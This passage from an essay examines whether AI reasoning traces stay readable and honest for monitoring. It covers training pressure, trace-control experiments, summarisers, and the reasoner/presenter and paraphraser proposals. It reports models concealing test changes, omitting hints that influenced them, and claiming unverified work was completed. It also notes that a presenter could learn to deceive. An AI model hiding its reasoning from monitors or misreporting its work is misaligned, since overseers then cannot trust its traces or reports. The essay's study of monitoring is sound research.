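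DeepSeek trained R1 with a language reward, which targets form, and a harmlessness score, which targets content. Rewards for form are much less risky than rewards for content, but some are riskier than others. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* warns that optimising traces to be shorter, more readable or more consistent in style could also make them less reliable as a record.

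A length penalty is the clearest example of how training for readability could hide what overseers want to see. It rewards the agent for dropping any sentence it doesn't need, which may include "so I'll change the test". A language model that grades traces for clarity could also lead the agent to leave out doubts and changes of mind that overseers want to see, if it scores tidy arguments higher. DeepSeek's language reward avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what the words mean, but that is also why it does little for readability.

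Korbak and colleagues think that rewarding the content of the reasoning directly might still make models reason more safely, and that it could help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They would consider this reasonable if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. But a developer needs some independent way to tell whether the model is better aligned or has only learned to write as if it were, because the trace is no longer much help with that.

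### Does training the answer change the trace?

Leaving the trace out of the reward may not fully protect it, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training on the answer can also change the trace. Korbak and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which seeing the trace may affect how people rate the answer, and a reward model trained on those ratings then passes their preference on to the chatbot.

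For the same reason, showing traces to users can make them less useful to overseers. A company that publishes its model's traces will worry about anything embarrassing in them and will be tempted to train the model to look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to publish them. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1-preview's traces mainly to protect them from this pressure, and secondarily to prevent competitors from training on them. On this view, an overseer who wants informative traces should prefer that users don't read them.

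The traces of Anthropic's Claude models may be readable because Anthropic's extensive work on how Claude talks to people spilled over into them. Anthropic also trained traces directly in some earlier models, which would explain the clear English equally well. A company that trains answers heavily but never rewards or reuses traces would provide clearer evidence of spill-over.

Even if spill-over makes Claude's traces readable, it may not make them more revealing. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint less often than DeepSeek's R1 did. This is only one pair of models, and they differ in many ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that more readable traces are also more revealing.

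Astra's traces are also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI believes it put little direct pressure on them, yet some describe workarounds in milder language than Sol's do. Spill-over could explain this, but so could ordinary changes in training data. Pachocki's first cause is close to spill-over, since a model that writes to a colleague mid-reasoning gets trained on that message. Spill-over therefore has a plausible mechanism and some suggestive cases. A proper test would train two copies of a model that differ only in how the developer rewards their answers, then compare how readable their traces are and how much a monitor can learn from them.

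### Asking for a different trace

If training the trace is risky, a developer could instead tell the model to reason in a way that people can follow. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested how well models obey instructions about their traces. The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks by combining questions from existing benchmarks with instructions such as using only lowercase letters in the trace or adding a given word to every sentence. They then measured the share of traces that complied.

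The 13 models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They usually seemed to understand the instruction, and often remarked in the trace that they were breaking it, but continued. Larger models did somewhat better, but all of them did worse when they reasoned for longer. One small open model's compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for more effective prompts, but these helped little with new kinds of instruction.

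OpenAI's examples don't include a request to write clearly, which might be easier to satisfy than a rule about capital letters because most traces are already in fairly ordinary language. Qi and colleagues found models that thought in English when told to think in French, which suggests that larger changes are harder to get by asking. The standing instruction that made Opus 5 stop inventing jargon applied to what it told the user, and might not affect its trace.

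OpenAI's title calls this failure good news. A model that can't keep its trace in lowercase probably can't disguise its reasoning there either, so an overseer has more reason to trust the trace. Six months later, Astra had largely lost this limitation. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The comparison uses traces of similar length because short ones are easier to control. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its working.

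A user who wants a readable reasoning trace from Astra might now get one just by asking. An overseer would have less reason to trust that trace, because a model that can adjust its trace on request has more control over what the trace shows. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the increase in this control in future models. If it succeeds, asking for a more readable trace will become less likely to work.

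## Separating the reasoning from the explanation

If rewarding a trace for its appearance makes it less informative, and instructions about the trace work unpredictably, a developer can leave the trace alone and give users a separate explanation written for them. The model then reasons in whatever form produces the best answers, and the developer seems to avoid choosing between readability and performance. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* recommends this arrangement.

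The proposal to separate the reasoning from the explanation works only if the explanation serves the same purposes for people as a readable reasoning trace would have. Most large developers already separate the two, but their reasoning traces have so far been mostly in English, so current products are only a partial test of the proposal.

### What users see

In early 2025 DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic showed users the raw reasoning traces of R1, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* commented that users enjoyed seeing the reasoning and that it built trust. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole trace. Ronacher finds that such traces can be long and confusing, and he thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

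OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces since o1-preview. One model writes the trace and the answer, and a separate summariser writes a short account of the trace for the user. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series models and GPT-5.5 provide only such summaries. The exception is gpt-oss, whose raw traces any developer can read. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on these traces.

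Google and Anthropic now show users summaries too, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) also found that all three companies had stopped returning traces as plain text, and that the hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries. But *Beyond Training* lists a setting in which Anthropic returns the raw trace to developers. The two accounts may describe different models, since Anthropic's documentation, *Extended thinking*, already distinguished between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in mid-2025.

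### Why OpenAI hid o1's traces

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1-preview, gives the company's reasons. The main argument has four steps:

1. If a trace is faithful and legible, the developer can monitor it for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
2. For this to work, the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI can't train policy compliance or user preferences into the trace.
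3. A trace without that training may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want users to see.
4. OpenAI should therefore hide the trace.

The announcement also gives user experience and competitive advantage as reasons, but doesn't rank them. Pachocki later said that protecting the trace came first and competition second. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the traces. As someone who builds software on these models, he was unhappy with the decision.

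The first two steps don't require secrecy, because a company could show users a trace and refuse to train on their reactions. Hiding the trace makes it easier to stick to that policy, since users can't complain about text they never see. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means users lose access to the trace.

Step 1 also assumes that the trace stays legible. OpenAI gave up control over the trace's content so that it could monitor the trace, which it couldn't do if the trace became a private code. Its argument therefore supports giving people a separate text, but it doesn't support letting the trace become illegible.

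OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This may matter more to users than the summary does. In the credit card example, "assuming no interest" is most useful in the answer, where the user is certain to look.

### Claude's visible thinking

Five months later, Anthropic started from a similar view of training but made the opposite decision about display, showing users the model's thinking. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the company explains that it did not apply its standard character training, which shapes Claude's personality, to the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wanted to give the model "maximum leeway" to think whatever was needed to reach the answer. It warned that the thinking would sound more detached than Claude's normal replies and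 would include some wrong and half-formed ideas.

Anthropic gave three reasons for showing users a model's thinking. Users could understand and check answers more easily, researchers had already used contradictions between a model's thinking and its replies to look for deception, and many people found the thinking interesting. The company was cautious about the first two reasons because its own results suggested that models' decisions very often depend on factors that don't appear in their thinking. It therefore said that monitoring the thinking couldn't support strong claims about safety.

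Anthropic also listed risks of showing Claude's thinking. People could use it to learn how to get around Claude's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be shown might think less predictably or hide some of them. In rare cases where the thinking contained potentially harmful material, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest was unavailable. It called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

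Anthropic showed that a company can publish reasoning traces without training them to suit user preferences, at least for a while. Its later move to summaries suggests that this is hard to sustain, although the risks it listed in 2025 concerned misuse and concealment more than readability.

### A reasoner and a presenter

Both companies used one model for the trace and the answer, so training for pleasant answers could still affect the trace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, proposed using two models. The first, which he called the "shoggoth" after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, does the reasoning. The developer rewards it for reaching good results and doesn't train its trace to look acceptable. The second, the "face", reads the trace and the conclusion and writes the reply. The developer trains only the face for tone and company policy.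 Because the two models have separate weights, training the face to please people shouldn't change the shoggoth's trace.

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, reports a small test of a simplified version of the method. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and penalised the word "detector" in the answer but not in the trace. When one model wrote both the trace and the answer, the word also became rarer in the trace and could disappear entirely. When separate models wrote them, the word sometimes survived in the trace, but results varied widely between runs. The researchers call this "some positive evidence" for the method.

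Even when the reasoner and the presenter have separate weights, rewards for the explanation can still influence the reasoning. A trace that never mentions the detector makes it easier for the presenter to avoid the word, so training will favour such traces if the reward for avoiding it also reaches the reasoner. The developer can prevent this by rewarding the reasoner only for correct results. That is harder when the result is advice about a letter or a job, because the only available score may be how much people liked the reply.

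In *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, Abram Demski thinks the proposal makes a good experiment but a poor safety method for a product. A presenter rewarded for pleasing people may learn to conceal what they would dislike. The reasoner doesn't have to conceal anything, but training still reinforces thoughts that help a deceptive presenter, so the pair can be as deceptive as a single model. If the trace revealed deception, a company that had promised not to train on it would have to discard the model, but he thinks the company would more likely make excuses.

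One reply in the same discussion is that the presenter could be a model too weak to scheme on its own, so any clever deception would have to appear in the trace. Demski accepts that a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none. Even so, the company benefits first, because it can read the trace. Users see only the presenter's reply, so they benefit only if the company acts on what it finds.

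The third component in Demski's title is a paraphraser, a model that rewords the trace to remove any meaning hidden in the choice of words. If the reasoner had been using "marinade" as a private cue, for example, replacing it with "soak" would remove the cue. Demski warns that the paraphraser must know many ways to express the same meaning and must not respond to hidden signals. With a paraphraser, the reasoner in Kokotajlo's arrangement isn't trained to please and can't develop a private language. The arrangement is therefore a way to keep reasoning honest, but it offers little to a developer who wants the trace to take whatever form is most efficient.

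### What the saving buys

A developer could save money by compressing the reasoning trace and adding a summary. Suppose output costs $20 per million tokens. A readable trace of 10,000 tokens would cost $0.20, while a compressed trace of 4,000 tokens with a 500-token summary would cost $0.09, excluding the cost of having the summariser read the trace. The developer would save $0.11 per question, or $110,000 over a million questions.

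All of this saving comes from the shorter trace, and some of it doesn't require a private language. TokenSkip cut one model's traces by about 42 per cent and left them mostly readable. If the same cut worked here, the readable trace would shrink to about 5,800 tokens and cost just under $0.13 with a summary. The private language would then account for less than 4 of the 11 cents saved.

Misleading summaries can quickly cancel the saving. Suppose each one costs the user $100 on average, for instance in unexpected interest on a debt. The 11 cents saved per answer are then lost if private reasoning leads to one extra misleading summary in about 900 answers. If a mistake costs only $1, the break-even rate is one in nine. A compressed trace is therefore much better value for casual questions than for advice about money or health. It is also good value where the user can test the result directly,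 for example by running a program.

Developers who pay for a model by the token would share in the money saved, because they are billed for reasoning tokens they can't see, as Willison objected about o1. Someone on a fixed subscription would risk being misled by a summary without saving any money.

### Translating a private language

A summariser only has to shorten a trace written in ordinary English. If the trace has drifted from English, the summariser has to interpret it first, and it may not detect the drift. For example, it could repeat o3's "watchers" without explaining that the word meant whoever might be grading the model.

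*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that a separate AI system could decode reasoning written in a private code, or translate the internal states of a model with latent reasoning, into text that a monitor can check. The translation wouldn't have to be a completely faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and reasoning about harmless tasks could stay hidden. These looser requirements help overseers, who mainly need to catch dangerous plans, but they don't help a user who wants to know why the model chose one treatment over another.

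The main difficulty is training the translator. A program that translates Italian can learn from texts in both languages, but nobody has correct translations of a code that only one model uses. The developer could reward the translator whenever its text leads a reader to the model's answer. In the earlier trace "25, 90, 105" for 36 + 59, every number is ten too high. The translation "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1, so 95" would earn the full reward because it is clear and leads to the right answer, but it doesn't show how the model used the numbers.

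Changing the trace gives a better test. Suppose an overseer replaces 90 with 100, deletes the last number, and lets the model continue. If the model is using the code, 100 stands for 90, and the answer becomes 15 + 90 = 105. A translator that has learned the code will predict 105 from the altered trace, while one that has only learned to write out school arithmetic will still give 95. This test is easy to do for a sum, but in a long trace the overseer has to choose which of thousands of steps to alter, and would learn little about the others.

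The model that wrote the trace is best able to translate its code, but overseers can't just trust its translation. A different model is more independent but would probably translate the code less accurately, since weaker models often can't use a strong model's short traces even when they are in English. A new training run might also change the code, so the developer would have to test the translator again.

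### What summaries leave out

Even when a trace is in English and the summariser interprets it correctly, the summary may leave out what the reader needs. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI describes training the summariser not to produce disallowed content. In a test on o1-preview, only 0.06 per cent of summaries contained disallowed content that was absent from the answer. The test did not measure accuracy, so a summary that left out the assumption of no interest would pass.

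The study by Palod and colleagues, from May 2026, comes closer to measuring what summaries do for users. They showed high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian entrance examination, with answers from DeepSeek's R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each person saw the answers alone or with one kind of explanation, decided whether each was correct, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. There were 25 people in each group:

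| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People judged more accurately with the raw trace than with the summary, although fewer found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so the 4-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The summaries also came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a better summariser might keep more of what people need.

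Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those who also saw the raw trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones. People who saw the summary accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote these arguments after R1 had finished, so a text can help people judge an answer without describing how the model found it.

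A separate summary of a model's reasoning could tell users about influences that the answer leaves out, but only if the reasoning mentions them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which an open-weight model's trace acknowledged that a misleading hint had influenced it. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the visible answer didn't mention the hint. For two models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was above 90 per cent. An accurate summary could tell the user about the hint, but if the summariser left it out, the user would have no sign of it. In 11.8 per cent of all cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it, so even an accurate summary of the trace would not reveal the influence.

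Leading commercial models show similar mismatches. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes tests from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 in which the model lacked the tools it needed. In its trace, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised this and often considered explaining it to the user, but its reply could still present unverified work as completed. A user who sees only the reply will think the model has checked the work. The trace is readable and contains the warning, so the user's protection depends on whether the summary includes it.

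Overseers inside the company can read the raw trace, but outside researchers often have to rely on a summary. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also describes a report of a model that gave answers its own reasoning had identified as incorrect, but the reasoning in that report was a summary from the public interface. An outsider can't be sure from a summary alone whether the contradiction was in the trace or came from the summariser.

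### Asking about reasoning afterwards

A user who doubts a summary can ask the model about it, but a model such as gpt-oss will usually have lost its reasoning trace by then. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series, keep their earlier reasoning, according to Panfilov and colleagues, so they can refer back to it even though the user can't see it.

A model with access to its trace may still give a misleading account of it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, which processed the hints as their own thoughts. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, but when asked directly about this influence, the models generally did not disclose it. Follow-up questions did help the monitors in OpenAI's study, but mostly through the new trace that the model wrote before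 replying. A user who sees only the reply and another summary would miss much of that benefit.

A separate summariser also complicates follow-up questions. Suppose the summary of the credit card answer says "checked that the interest rate doesn't matter", and the user asks the model why it doesn't. The model may not have written that sentence, and it won't see it unless the developer adds the summary to the conversation. In Kokotajlo's arrangement, the presenter would have written the sentence but not done the reasoning, so it would have to read the trace or pass the question to the reasoner.

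Losing the trace matters less when the user only wants a corrected answer. A model can redo the credit card calculation to include interest without seeing its old trace. If a patient asks why it preferred one treatment, the model can work through the choice again, but the reason it gives may not be the one that led to its first answer.
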